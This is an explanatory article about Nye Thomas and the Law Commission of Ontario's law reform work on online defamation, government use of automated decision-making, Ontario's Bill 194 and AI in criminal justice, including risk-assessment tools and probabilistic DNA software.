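# Nye Thomas and the Law Commission of Ontario's program on digital rights and technology law reform

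## Nye Thomas, the Law Commission of Ontario and the case for acting early

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) is an independent Canadian body that studies Ontario law and recommends changes to it. Since 2018 it has built a program on technology and legal rights. The program covers government use of artificial intelligence (AI), AI in policing and the criminal courts, online consumer contracts and, since 2026, deepfakes and workplace surveillance. Nye Thomas has been the LCO's executive director throughout. Much of the program is based on proactive law reform, the idea that governments should set rules for a technology before its harms are widespread, so that courts do not have to deal with the damage case by case.

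### A body that can only recommend

Legislatures change the law by passing statutes, judges change it by reinterpreting old rules, and occasionally a scandal forces a government to act. A law reform commission works more slowly. Its staff research a legal problem, consult the people it affects, and publish recommendations with their reasoning. In its early years, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) claimed that a commission has more time for research than a ministry or a court, and closer ties to government than academics often have. But a commission cannot make law. The Ontario government can implement the LCO's recommendations, ignore them or weaken them, as the law firm Gowling WLG noted in *LCO recommends new regime for online defamation*.

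Governments can also close a commission. Ontario created Canada's first modern one in 1964 and abolished it in 1996. The federal government abolished its own in 1993, revived it in 1996 and cut its funding again in 2006. That same year, Ontario's attorney general, Michael Bryant, proposed a new provincial commission, with some of its budget coming from outside government so that a hostile successor would find it harder to abolish. The legal blog Slaw relayed that account from the Toronto Star in *Ontario's Law Reform Commission Gets Closer* (2006).

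The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) was created on June 25, 2007, by an agreement among its founding partners rather than by statute. The partners were the Ministry of the Attorney General, the Law Foundation of Ontario (a grant-making body), the Law Society (which regulates the province's lawyers), Osgoode Hall Law School at York University in Toronto, and the deans of Ontario's other law schools. The LCO started with a promise of $1.2 million a year, in money and services, for five years. Its 2017 consultation paper, *Defamation in the Internet Age*, still listed the ministry as a funder, but by March 2020 the ministry was no longer listed. According to the LCO's *How We Make Change Happen*, the money now comes from the Law Foundation, the Law Society and Osgoode, and York University provides in-kind support.

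The ministry kept its seat on the board, though. Under the Law Commission of Ontario's *Good Governance Policy* (2025), each founding partner appoints one governor, another member represents the judiciary, and the board may add others. The board chooses the projects, approves the final reports and hires the executive director, who attends board meetings but doesn't vote.

Thomas took that job in October 2015. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Our Team* (2025) describes a career of more than 25 years in justice policy, most of it unrelated to computing. At Legal Aid Ontario, one of the world's largest legal aid plans, he was director general of policy and led a large increase in the income limits for people to qualify for help. He was also policy director for major provincial inquiries, including the Ipperwash Inquiry, which examined the police killing of an Indigenous protester. His legal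 aid background shows in the technology work, which often focuses on people who cannot afford to fight an official decision.

Thomas has a small staff, and different people write the reports. He is the first-named author of the 2021 report that sets out the case for early rules. He and Ryan Fritsch, one of the LCO's lawyers, wrote a paper on legal aid, *AI and Automated Decision-Making* (Fritsch and Thomas, 2019). He also co-wrote the issue papers on AI in criminal justice. He contributed to two other reports that colleagues mostly wrote, Sue Gratton's on defamation in 2020 and Susie Lindsay's on AI and legal accountability in 2022.

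### One project from start to finish

Patricia Hughes, then the LCO's executive director, remarked in *Reflecting on the Law Commission of Ontario's Approach and Method* (2012) that a commission's method can shape its recommendations. The defamation project is a good one to follow because it has been through every stage and was the LCO's first large project on internet law.

The Law Commission of Ontario begins a project by choosing a subject. Its *Join the Conversation* explains that any person or organisation in Ontario may propose one. A committee of the board reviews the proposals and the full board decides. The subject should affect many Ontarians, and reform should be timely. In an early statement of its mandate, the Commission added that although it takes no instructions from government, it also considers whether the government is interested, because the uptake of its advice is one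 measure of success.

Defamation met these tests easily. The law protects reputation against false statements, and lawyers had developed most of it with newspapers and broadcasters in mind. By the 2010s the typical new defendant was an individual with a grudge who posted from an anonymous account. The British Columbia branch of the Canadian Bar Association reported in *Rethinking Defamation* that the LCO had been consulting judges and defamation lawyers across the country since early 2016. The LCO set up an advisory committee that included a sitting judge, a ministry lawyer, a Toronto Star editor, media lawyers and academics. It also commissioned outside research. Four papers were out by August 2017, when Kleefeld (2017) circulated their titles to fellow legal scholars, and one of them dealt with how young people see online reputation. The LCO published its consultation paper in November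 2017 and, after more consultation, released its final report with 39 recommendations on March 12, 2020.

The central proposal of *Defamation Law in the Internet Age* (Gratton, 2020) is a procedure called notice and takedown. A person who believes a post defames them notifies the platform. The platform forwards the complaint to the author without judging it, and the author has two days to answer. If the author doesn't answer, the platform must remove the post. If the author objects, the post stays up and the complainant has to pursue the author directly. Platforms that ignore these duties would face fines, but the law would stop treating them as publishers of material they only host. The Law Commission of Ontario presented this limit on liability as a protection for free speech, because a platform that risks liability for its users' words has a reason to delete anything controversial, defamatory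 or not.

Some media lawyers had told the LCO that the existing law was fine. Others objected from the opposite side. After the report came out, Attorney General Doug Downey asked lawyers for comments, and Howard Winkler, who acts for both plaintiffs and media defendants, sent 27 pages. Winkler told LegalMattersCanada.ca that the review was thorough but that the takedown rule favoured anonymous authors too much. An author could keep a post up just by objecting, while the victim might spend tens of thousands of dollars on court orders to find out whom to sue. The criticism is fair, and the problem affects the same people Thomas had in mind when he said, in a Law Commission of Ontario (2020) release, that many victims of online attacks had no practical remedy.

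Legislation took much longer than the report. By the spring of 2026, the province had introduced a Defamation Act to replace the old Libel and Slander Act. The local news site thebull.ca reported that the new Act would let courts order third parties to take down harmful content, and would treat a publication and its later repeats by the same publisher as one claim. Both ideas resemble LCO recommendations, but the reported removal power belongs to judges, and the LCO wanted to keep most disputes from reaching a judge.

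The last step is making submissions to government, which the LCO also does when someone else's bill is before the legislature. In 2024 it asked for substantial amendments to Bill 194, Ontario's first bill on public sector AI, as Law360 reported in *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says*.

### Advisers with a stake in the answer

The Law Commission of Ontario has only a handful of lawyers and needs outside advisers to explain how a police force buys software or how a court office handles evidence. Its criminal justice project, which ended with a final report in October 2026, had an advisory committee with members from the Toronto police, the ministries responsible for policing and prosecutions, the office of the chief justice of the Superior Court, Legal Aid Ontario and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. Recommendations discussed with such a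 committee are less likely to fail on a practical detail, and the officials who would have to carry them out have at least heard the reasons for them.

The same arrangement gives those who would be subject to a proposed rule an early say in it. Industry has a smaller presence than government on these committees, but the newspaper editor on the defamation project was advising on her own industry's liability. One person can also hold more than one role. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI at Trial* (2025) names Jane Mallen among the people involved in the project and lists her affiliations as the Ministry of the Attorney General and the LCO's own board. Mallen was an assistant deputy attorney general, a senior official in the ministry that would receive much of the advice. The board's conflict rules require governors to step out of decisions where they have a conflict, and tell them not to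 meet people who want to lobby them. As an exception to the lobbying rule, governors may discuss LCO business with the body that appointed them, and the ministry is one of those bodies.

It is hard to tell from outside how much this influences the results. A standard disclaimer states that the findings do not necessarily represent the advisers' views, which protects everyone but leaves readers unable to learn who disagreed with what. The recommendations are some evidence against capture. The defamation report went ahead against the wishes of part of the media bar, and the criminal justice report calls for binding legislation and a dedicated supervisory body for AI, neither of which a police service would obviously request. There is still a milder risk that the committee agrees on "clear legal standards" in general and the disagreements resurface only when somebody drafts the clause.

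### Growth through partnerships

The technology program began in March 2018, when the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) held a roundtable on digital rights with the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The LCO's *Accountable AI* (2022) lists the work that followed. In March 2019 the LCO held a forum on AI in criminal justice with the Criminal Lawyers' Association, a human rights program at the University of Toronto, and the Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital surveillance. Two months later the LCO, Osgoode and Element AI, a Montreal company, produced a primer on AI for lawyers. A forum on civil and administrative justice followed in December.

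These early partners supplied knowledge that a law reform body did not have, and the events were mostly about learning. But the work with the Ontario Digital Service, the provincial government's technology arm, brought in the people building the systems. Over four workshops in late 2020, government lawyers, policy staff, managers and technologists joined the LCO in following an AI system from design through operation and evaluation to legal challenge. The Law Times article *Law Commission of Ontario releases report on AI and automated decision-making systems* summarised the outcome as eight insights, including the need for clear legal rules and for a wide range of expertise at every stage. Within weeks the LCO had published its own proposals for regulation. In November 2021 it worked with the University of Ottawa to compare European and Canadian AI rules, and it later worked with the Ontario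 Human Rights Commission on a tool for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights.

The newest partnership is a research fellowship with Osgoode. Carolino (2026) reported in *Law Commission, Osgoode name first access to justice research fellow* that the first fellow, law professor Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, will draft a framework for the use of algorithms in Ontario's administrative justice system. Effoduh will focus on people who appear before three tribunals that deal with human rights, housing and social benefits. Partnerships also let a small office take on more work. In its *Strategic Plan 2026-2028*, the Law Commission of Ontario lists funding and staff retention among the problems to fix and promises shorter, more timely reports.

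### "The train is coming"

Thomas argued for proactive law reform most plainly in a 2021 Canadian Lawyer article, *The train is coming*. Public bodies were adopting AI and automated decision-making (ADM) for bail, welfare and access to services. ADM is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. Thomas said these tools could do a great deal of good but had a record of harm elsewhere, and that Canada could learn from that record before it faced the same problems.

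Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay (2021) make the argument at greater length in *Regulating AI*, beginning with the lack of provincial rules. The federal government had a directive on automated decisions, but no province had an equivalent, so hundreds or thousands of police services, child welfare agencies, hospitals and municipalities could adopt automated decision systems with no dedicated rules.

Thomas and colleagues think the courts could not fill the gap, because a lawsuit deals with one person's case after the harm, while a biased or secretive system affects everyone it processes. A year later, the LCO argued in *Accountable AI* that without rules set in advance, ministries, tribunals and courts would have to answer the same legal and technical questions one case at a time, causing delay, inconsistent decisions and avoidable cost. The LCO would keep litigation alongside regulation, and accepts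 in the same report that regulation will achieve little unless people can also challenge a decision and get a remedy.

The other alternative is voluntary ethics guidelines, but these are not binding. The European Commission's expert group wrote one of the more careful sets, and offered it as a self-assessment tool that organisations could use as they saw fit. Even the federal directive, which departments must follow, gives citizens no grounds to sue. Thomas also had doubts about "ethical AI" as a general label. At a legal symposium that Law Times covered in *'Ethical' artificial intelligence no silver bullet to due process issues, says panel*, he said that fairness is "context specific", so what is fair in a criminal court may not be fair in an administrative tribunal. Thomas and colleagues therefore want legislation as the foundation, with guidelines and standards adding detail. The LCO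 calls this the mixed model.

One weakness in the argument is that Thomas and colleagues inferred the danger from other countries. They acknowledged in 2021 that no study or survey described how Canadian governments were using these tools.

### Three failures abroad

They cite foreign cases from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Three of the best-known cases are systems for detecting benefit fraud or overpayment.

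Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Anyone with uneven earnings, such as a student with a summer job, could appear to have underreported their income, and then had to disprove the debt. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in June 2021, he said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

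Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' records with those of employers and, where they differed, could issue a finding of fraud with no human review. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, and the agency took it from wages and tax refunds. When the agency rechecked about 22,000 fully automated findings, it found no fraud in 93 per cent of them. Estimates that include partly automated cases put the number of people it wrongly accused at around 40,000. Claimants sued in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court did not confirm until July 2022 that they could seek damages from the state, which agreed to pay $20 million that October.

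The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined government records such as tax, benefits and housing data to flag people who might be committing fraud, and the authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups took the state to court. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, in part because outsiders could not check how the system calculated its risk scores. The court did not count individual victims. The government did not appeal.

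The first two cases support the LCO's complaint about litigation. Robodebt ran for about four years before the government admitted in court that it was unlawful, and Michigan's claimants waited seven years for a settlement. SyRI supports the case for early legislation less well, because it had its own statute from the start. That statute did not prevent the trouble, and a lawsuit under a general human rights treaty ended the system. Early legislation can authorise a bad system as easily as it can restrain one. Thomas and colleagues do ask for more than a statute. They want disclosure, public registers, impact assessments, independent oversight and remedies, and SyRI suggests that these matter more than the timing of the law.

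### Rules that may age badly

The main objection to acting early is that legislators will get it wrong. AI is hard to define, and a definition may be so broad that it covers harmless office software or so narrow that it is out of date within a few years. In either case, public bodies may give up on useful tools because the paperwork is not worth it. A New York City task force had trouble defining AI and proposed a framework for sorting systems by their characteristics instead of a fixed definition.

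Thomas and colleagues call these risks "real, but not insurmountable", and still recommend an explicit and expansive definition. They argue that unless the law states which systems it covers, nobody can hold an agency accountable under it. Robodebt supports their case for a broad definition, since its core was simple averaging and a definition limited to sophisticated AI would have missed it. The mixed model addresses much of the worry about rules becoming outdated, because a government can revise a guideline or a technical standard faster than a statute. They also argue that rules support innovation rather than stifle it, since people trust a regulated system more and a court is less likely to strike it down.

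That last claim is plausible, but they offer it as a principle, not a finding. The worry about breadth is also still partly justified, since they want baseline requirements for every government system whatever its risk, and even a light requirement creates work when it applies to thousands of harmless tools. But the LCO has shown restraint. In 2022 it considered a new individual right to contest AI decisions and declined to recommend one for the time being, because too many legal, technical and operational questions were still open.

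## Rules for government use of AI and automated decisions

### A federal directive with a short reach

When the LCO proposed rules for public sector AI in 2021, Canada already had one working model, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Federal Directive), which had been in effect since April 2019. It covers any system or statistical tool that makes or recommends an administrative decision about a federal department's clients. Before using such a system, the department must answer about 60 questions in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The department must also publish the assessment. At every level, it must check its data, monitor results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Other requirements, such as those for peer review, staff training and human involvement, increase with the level.

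Thomas and colleagues admired this design and built on it. Their main complaint was that it did not cover the provinces or the public bodies under them. Even at the federal level, it exempted national security, probably missed tools such as predictive policing, and did not explicitly require systems to comply with human rights law or the Charter, the part of Canada's constitution that protects individual rights.

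### The parts of the mixed model

The binding part of the LCO's mixed model starts with minimum duties for every government system and adds further duties at several levels of risk. An agency that underrated the risk of its own system would still have to meet the minimum. Thomas and colleagues preferred this approach, which follows Canada's federal rules, to two alternatives. The European Commission's 2020 white paper proposed binding rules for high-risk AI and a voluntary label for the rest, and critics asked who would decide what counted as low risk. A Washington State bill would have imposed the same detailed duties on every system.

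The next part is a mandatory AI register, a public website that lists the systems a government uses and describes how they work. Ontario already had a voluntary one, and its history is good evidence for making registers compulsory. In March 2021 the province's catalogue listed eight tools, including a COVID-19 self-assessment and a courthouse screening tool. When the Law Commission of Ontario checked again for *Bill 194*, its June 2024 submission to the province, the catalogue listed the same eight. Because listing was voluntary, outsiders couldn't tell whether ministries had adopted nothing new in three years or had left new systems out.

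Thomas and colleagues wanted each register entry to include an impact assessment stating what the system is for, how it complies with the Charter and human rights law, how someone can appeal a decision, and how the public took part in the design. They also wanted agencies to disclose the training data, the factors a tool uses and their weights, and exactly what it predicts and over what period. Vendors often call such details trade secrets, so governments would have to write disclosure into their purchasing contracts.

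Agencies would also have to test their systems regularly for accuracy and bias. The Federal Directive permitted outside reviews but did not require them. The LCO would make them mandatory and include people from the affected communities among the reviewers.

The last parts are remedies for individuals and an independent body to oversee government AI as a whole. The argument for an oversight body came from the New Zealand Law Foundation, which pointed out that people harmed by an algorithm usually lack the knowledge or money to fight it, and that they see only their own case. In 2021 the LCO was unsure whether to give this job to a privacy commissioner, a human rights commission or a new body.

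### Thomas on the choices governments face

By 2024, the debate in many places had moved from whether to regulate AI to how. In a paper that March, also titled *Regulating AI*, Thomas described five questions: whether to use ethical guidelines or binding law, whether legislation should be general or targeted, how to sort systems by risk, what to disclose and to whom, and how to enforce the rules.

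Governments had taken very different approaches to regulating AI. The European Union's AI Act was more than 100 pages long and covered both public and private systems. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, then before Parliament, was about ten pages long and left out most of the public sector. Britain had no AI statute and asked existing regulators to apply five principles. In the United States, New York City had a law on hiring software, and more than 20 jurisdictions had banned or restricted police use of facial recognition.

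Thomas saw a trade-off between general and targeted laws. A general statute can cover every system in a jurisdiction but barely addresses the particular dangers of, for example, policing, while targeted laws leave gaps between them. He wanted both federal and provincial framework statutes. He thought the outcome of a risk assessment could depend on who draws up the risk categories, who assesses a system and who reviews that assessment. He also described the federal bill as "shell" legislation because it left most of its content to later regulations, a criticism soon made of Ontario's law as well.

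### When one person objects

The Law Commission of Ontario published *Accountable AI*, a report with 19 recommendations, in June 2022. The report discusses at length the position of people who say an automated system treated them wrongly.

The LCO concluded that Ontario's existing human rights framework was not enough where governments rely on AI. Discrimination law already applies to biased algorithms, but much of the difficulty is in proving discrimination, since the evidence may be inside software that the complainant cannot examine. The LCO proposed a provincial strategy that would set standards of evidence, measures of bias and rules on accommodation, which is the duty to adjust a service to a person's needs, such as those arising from a disability. The strategy would also help policymakers decide which uses of AI to prohibit. The LCO also saw potential benefits in AI, since the same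 data analysis that repeats past discrimination can help expose it.

Administrative law, which governs official decisions, requires procedural fairness, including notice, a chance to be heard and often reasons. It is unclear what each of these requires when an agency uses software. An agency might satisfy the notice requirement by mentioning that it used an AI system, or it might have to explain which data the system relied on and how it weighed them. A court also needs some reasoning to review when it assesses whether a decision was reasonable. The LCO recommended a provincial directive, modelled on the federal one, to answer such questions before cases arose. Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo raise a more fundamental objection, arguing that agencies received their powers because of their expertise and discretion and give up both when they automate. The LCO considered it too early to settle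 that argument.

Ontario's Crown Liability and Proceedings Act, 2019 limits claims against the provincial government. The LCO feared that the Act could block negligence suits over how the province builds or relies on AI, and recommended that the government not use it to block such suits. Even without that barrier, the LCO thought that perhaps only the litigants with the most resources could challenge many AI-based decisions, which would leave out many of the low-income, Indigenous and racialised people most exposed to them.

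The LCO declined to recommend a separate right to contest AI decisions, partly because of open legal and technical questions and partly because it thought regulation and reforms to human rights and administrative law should come first. That order is sensible, because a right to contest is of little use to someone who does not know that an agency used AI or who cannot get the information needed to show what went wrong.

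### The human rights impact assessment

In November 2024 the LCO and the Ontario Human Rights Commission put one of the 2022 recommendations into practice by releasing a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), a step-by-step guide for public and private organisations. The LCO describes it as the first HRIA for AI to be based on Canadian human rights law.

The LCO had explained in its June 2024 submission how such assessments should work. A team works through a structured questionnaire. The team should include developers, lawyers, compliance staff, program managers and members of the communities the system is likely to affect. It compares the system with fixed criteria, identifies the risks and chooses ways to reduce them, such as an outside audit, a technique for removing bias or a requirement that the system's results be explainable. Riskier systems need more of these measures. The team discloses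 the assessment in some form, so that an organisation cannot quietly understate the risk, and repeats it at intervals because a system's behaviour can change over time.

The LCO warned that such assessments cannot solve every problem, partly because rating a system's risk is different from deciding whether it violates someone's rights. A risk rating balances possible harm against efficiency, but human rights usually take priority over efficiency, so a system outside the high-risk category can still discriminate. The LCO also expected organisations to use voluntary assessments inconsistently. Its own HRIA is voluntary, since neither Ontario's AI statute nor the province's internal AI directive requires anyone to use it. The LCO and the Human Rights Commission are revising the HRIA after consultations and changes in the law, and the LCO lists the new version as forthcoming.

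### An illustration: screening benefit claims for fraud

In a fictional example, a benefits agency buys software that scores 10,000 claimants for possible fraud and sends the highest scores to investigators. Under the LCO's full scheme, the agency would first state the tool's purpose and the statutory objective it serves, which would make it harder to reuse the scores for another purpose. It would also list the tool on the public register. The LCO suggested that Ontario seriously consider classing benefits decisions as high-risk. If the province did so, the heavier duties would apply, including an independent audit of the data and design.

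The agency would then test the tool for bias. Suppose that 2,000 of the claimants have a disability. The tool wrongly flags 120 of them, or 6 per cent, and 160 of the other 8,000, or 2 per cent. The overall rate of 2.8 per cent looks low, but people with disabilities are three times as likely as other claimants to face a baseless investigation. Perhaps the software treats irregular medical expenses as suspicious. The agency would have to find the cause, change the tool or abandon it, and report on its performance after launch.

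Claimants would be notified if the tool had influenced their case, and they would receive an explanation and information about how to contest the decision. A named agency official would be responsible for compliance, and a provincial commissioner could check other agencies for the same fault. Mistakes would still happen. Investigators may trust a high score more than the case file, and a frightened claimant may not act on a notice. But the public would know about the tool before anyone was accused on the basis of its results.

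### The argument over Bill 194

Bill 194 was Ontario's chance to put such a scheme into law. Its AI provisions filled three sections, about a page and a half. The Government of Ontario's *Strengthening cyber security and building trust in the public sector* said the government would develop the regulations later, in consultation with public bodies, experts and the public. At a committee hearing in November 2024, the government's side said Ontario would be among the first in Canada to regulate cyber security, children's data and public sector AI together (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, also gives the case for a short statute, which is that an enabling law provides a durable foundation and lets the government refine the requirements as technology and risks change.

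The LCO responded in June with 11 recommendations. It objected that the bill mentioned privacy but not human rights or procedural fairness, and that nothing guaranteed the regulations would fill the gaps. The legislature also does not debate regulations. The Ontario Bar Association made the same point in its submission on the bill, *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024*. The association accepted that the government needed some flexibility, but said that virtually all the substance would be in regulations and directives, and that it was hard to comment usefully on rules nobody had seen.

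The government's argument works for technical standards, which the LCO's mixed model also leaves to instruments that are easy to revise. It works less well for the LCO's main requests, such as a public register and a law that covers police, because decisions about those do not depend on what AI can do next year.

In November the Law Commission of Ontario sent the legislature's justice committee a second submission, also titled *Bill 194* (2024), with ten recommendations and draft clauses for many of them. By then it had decided to recommend a new AI commissioner, whom an all-party panel would select unanimously. In June it had suggested that individuals should receive notice and sometimes be able to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker. The November draft clause kept the notice but not the opt-out.

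The second submission is dated November 15, 2024, ten days before the bill received royal assent. *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, identified only one significant amendment after first reading, which excluded the Legislative Assembly. The AI provisions became part of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (EDSTA).

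| What the LCO requested | What EDSTA provides |
|---|---|
| Human rights and procedural fairness among the law's aims | A preamble that mentions privacy only |
| Duties for all public bodies, with police, courts and tribunals named | Duties only for the bodies and uses that cabinet specifies |
| A public AI register | Public information "in accordance with the regulations" |
| A mandatory impact assessment | An "accountability framework" whose content cabinet may set |
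| Notice to individuals and of their right to contest | Disclosure, with details left to regulations |
| An independent AI commissioner | No commissioner; specified bodies must have a person oversee their AI use |
| A public review within two years | No review clause |

The LCO read the definition of a public sector entity as excluding police entirely. That reading is doubtful for municipal forces, since the definition borrows from Ontario's municipal freedom of information statute, which includes police service boards. Even if the definition covers these forces, cabinet would still have to extend the AI duties to them.

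The LCO had wanted regulation and individual remedies to support each other, but sections 12 and 13 of EDSTA separate them. Section 12 provides that the Act creates no private law duty of care, so a person cannot use the Act to establish the duty that a negligence claim requires. Under section 13, an agency's failure to comply does not affect the validity of its decision. The claimant in the fraud-screening example could still appeal on ordinary grounds, but could not overturn the decision just because the agency had broken EDSTA's rules.

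### What is in force in 2026

The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought the AI sections into force on January 29, 2025, along with the rest of the Act. The sections have no practical effect yet, because the duties apply only to organisations that cabinet names by regulation, and cabinet has not named any.

Ontario has made two regulations under the Act, both in effect since July 1, 2026. One deals with cyber security and the other requires school boards to notify families when they share students' data with outside software, according to the Government of Ontario's guide, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*. When the province filed the regulations in March, the law firm Hicks Morley's *Human Resources Legislative Update* (2026) noted that there was no regulation on AI. In September, the OECD entry still said the expected benefits depended on the approval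 of regulations. The Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* also refers to consultations on "potential requirements for the broader public sector".

Christopher Parsons, a research director at the provincial privacy commissioner's office, called EDSTA "no more than an empty shell" in April, as Urosevic (2026) reported in *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*. Parsons praised the law as a laudable and timely effort but objected, as the LCO had two years earlier, that the statute itself lacked the protections.

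For now, the working rules are in Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*, which took effect on December 1, 2024. It requires ministries and provincial agencies to justify each use of AI, assess its risk, apply controls proportionate to that risk and publish a list of uses. Where AI helps decide someone's eligibility for a benefit, they must disclose that and give the public a way to ask about it. The directive's principles include human rights and non-discrimination, which the LCO tried and failed to get into the statute. Much of the directive resembles the provincial directive that the LCO recommended in 2022, although the timing alone does not prove that the government was following its advice.

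The directive is weaker than the federal one in some respects. Ministries report their risk assessments to another ministry but have no general duty to publish them, and the directive expressly creates no new way to seek review of a decision. It also does not cover cities, hospitals, universities or school boards. A provincial agency running the fictional fraud-screening tool today would have to assess the risk and tell the public that it used AI. Neither the directive nor any regulation under EDSTA would require a city using the same tool to do either, though privacy and human rights law would still apply.

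Ontario's privacy and human rights commissions have issued joint AI principles, which they called "urgent and pressing" because the government was still working on its regulations, Global News reported. Teresa Scassa, a law professor who had advised the LCO on *Accountable AI*, also saw the principles as filling a gap left by the province's delay. The Ontario Human Rights Commission has since compared the principles with the directive to help ministries apply both. Ontario therefore has the guidance and internal directive that the mixed model calls for, but its statute has almost no content of its own.

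### Evidence in the civil courts

With so little in the statute, disputes over government AI are likely to depend on ordinary court procedure. In 2022 the LCO had few concerns about most of that procedure. It thought Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure would probably let the parties argue fairly about AI, and recommended monitoring the rules and considering AI-specific ones as the law developed. The LCO has since made submissions to the AI subcommittee of the Civil Rules Committee, which is responsible for the Rules of Civil Procedure.

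The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) was more worried about evidence. In *Accountable AI*, it warned that a plaintiff might face a burdensome or even impossible standard of proof when challenging a system whose workings nobody can explain. It considered the law of evidence flexible enough to adapt, but wanted the province to monitor whether the usual tests for expert evidence were adequate in AI cases. A case can be even harder to prove if a government or its supplier asks the court to seal the technical details. The LCO thought existing law could probably handle such requests, but that blanket sealing orders would be a problem.

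## AI in policing and the criminal courts

### Risk scores in American courts

In October 2020, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) published its first study of AI in criminal justice, *The Rise and Fall of Algorithms in American Criminal Justice*. The study was about the United States, where judges had used software for years to help with bail and sentencing decisions.

Many of these tools are points systems. Developers use past defendants' records to find which facts were associated with missed court dates or new arrests, and give each fact a weight. The Public Safety Assessment, which a private foundation developed from hundreds of thousands of cases, can be worked out on paper. To predict a missed court date, it gives one point for a charge already pending at the time of the arrest, one for any earlier conviction and one for a court date missed more than two years ago. One missed date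 in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. The total, from 0 to 7, is converted to a score from 1 to 6. A defendant with a pending charge and one recent missed date has three points and a score of 4. The score reflects how often a group of people with similar records missed court.

Reformers supported these tools because they wanted to end cash bail, which kept poor defendants in jail on minor charges while richer and sometimes more dangerous defendants paid for their release. New Jersey introduced the Public Safety Assessment statewide in 2017 and almost stopped using cash bail. At the end of 2018, its pretrial jail population was about 44 per cent lower than three years earlier, although the change in bail law probably caused much of the drop.

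Opinion began to turn in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined a commercial tool called COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23 per cent of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true. Suppose police later rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the tool flags 60 per cent of the people who are rearrested, and 60 per cent of its flags are correct. It therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who are not rearrested (40 per cent), but only 8 of the 80 in the second (10 per cent). Researchers proved that when the underlying rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise all of these measures.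 The rates themselves also depend partly on where police patrol and whom they arrest.

More than 100 American civil rights groups publicly opposed pretrial risk scores in 2018. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted them for years, withdrew its support in February 2020.

Canada had more time than the United States to decide whether to use AI in criminal justice. *Harnessing the Power of AI Technology* (Silver and Christian, 2020), a commentary on the LCO's report, described Canadian use as limited and hard to examine in depth. In Law Times' *AI use in U.S. criminal justice reinforced racialized decision-making*, Thomas advised that if Canada did adopt such tools, many groups should help develop them, not a few developers behind closed doors. The LCO also connected the American experience to anti-Black and anti-Indigenous racism in Ontario's own justice system. The Supreme Court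 of Canada had already addressed a related problem in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), holding that the federal prison service had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its risk tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

Wide participation would not remove the mathematical conflict in the COMPAS dispute, so somebody would still have to decide which errors matter most. That is a decision about justice, and it is better for a legislature or a court to make it openly than for a vendor to do so while setting up the software.

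### Software that interprets mixed DNA

The LCO then commissioned *AI Case Study* (Presser and Robertson, 2021), which examined probabilistic genotyping, a tool Canadian courts were already relying on. This software interprets DNA samples that are hard to read, often because they contain traces of several people.

The software compares many possible combinations of DNA profiles with the sample. It then calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if an unknown person had. Jurors can easily misread this ratio. If any of 100,000 people could equally well have touched a gun, and there is no other evidence, even a ratio of 10,000 leaves the odds at about ten to one against the suspect having touched it. The ratio also depends on the program and its assumptions, such as how many people contributed to the sample. In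 a New York murder case, one program linked the defendant to a sample while a rival program gave an inconclusive result. The judge excluded the evidence in 2016.

Presser and Robertson, both criminal defence lawyers at the time, asked whether evidence from probabilistic genotyping software could meet the Charter's standards of due process and transparency. According to Law Times' *‘Urgent and comprehensive action’ needed on use of probabilistic genotyping*, they found no Canadian case in which anyone had clearly told the court about the factors that affect the software's reliability. Robertson said the defendant in one Quebec case asked for but did not get disclosure about how the laboratory used the technique.

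These findings do not show that the software gave wrong answers, and a written judgment may leave out points that counsel raised or settled before trial. Canadian forensic scientists, through their working group on DNA analysis methods, wrote a detailed response, which the LCO published alongside the study. It is still worrying that the cases show little sign of the defence testing the prosecution's evidence, as it is supposed to do at trial.

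### The issue papers and the consultations

The LCO widened its work to the whole criminal process in April 2025, when it released five issue papers. *Introduction and Summary* (Thomas and Fritsch, 2025) introduces the series and discusses what might happen if Canada fails to act. *Use of AI by Law Enforcement* (Fritsch, 2025) covers the investigation stage, including facial recognition.

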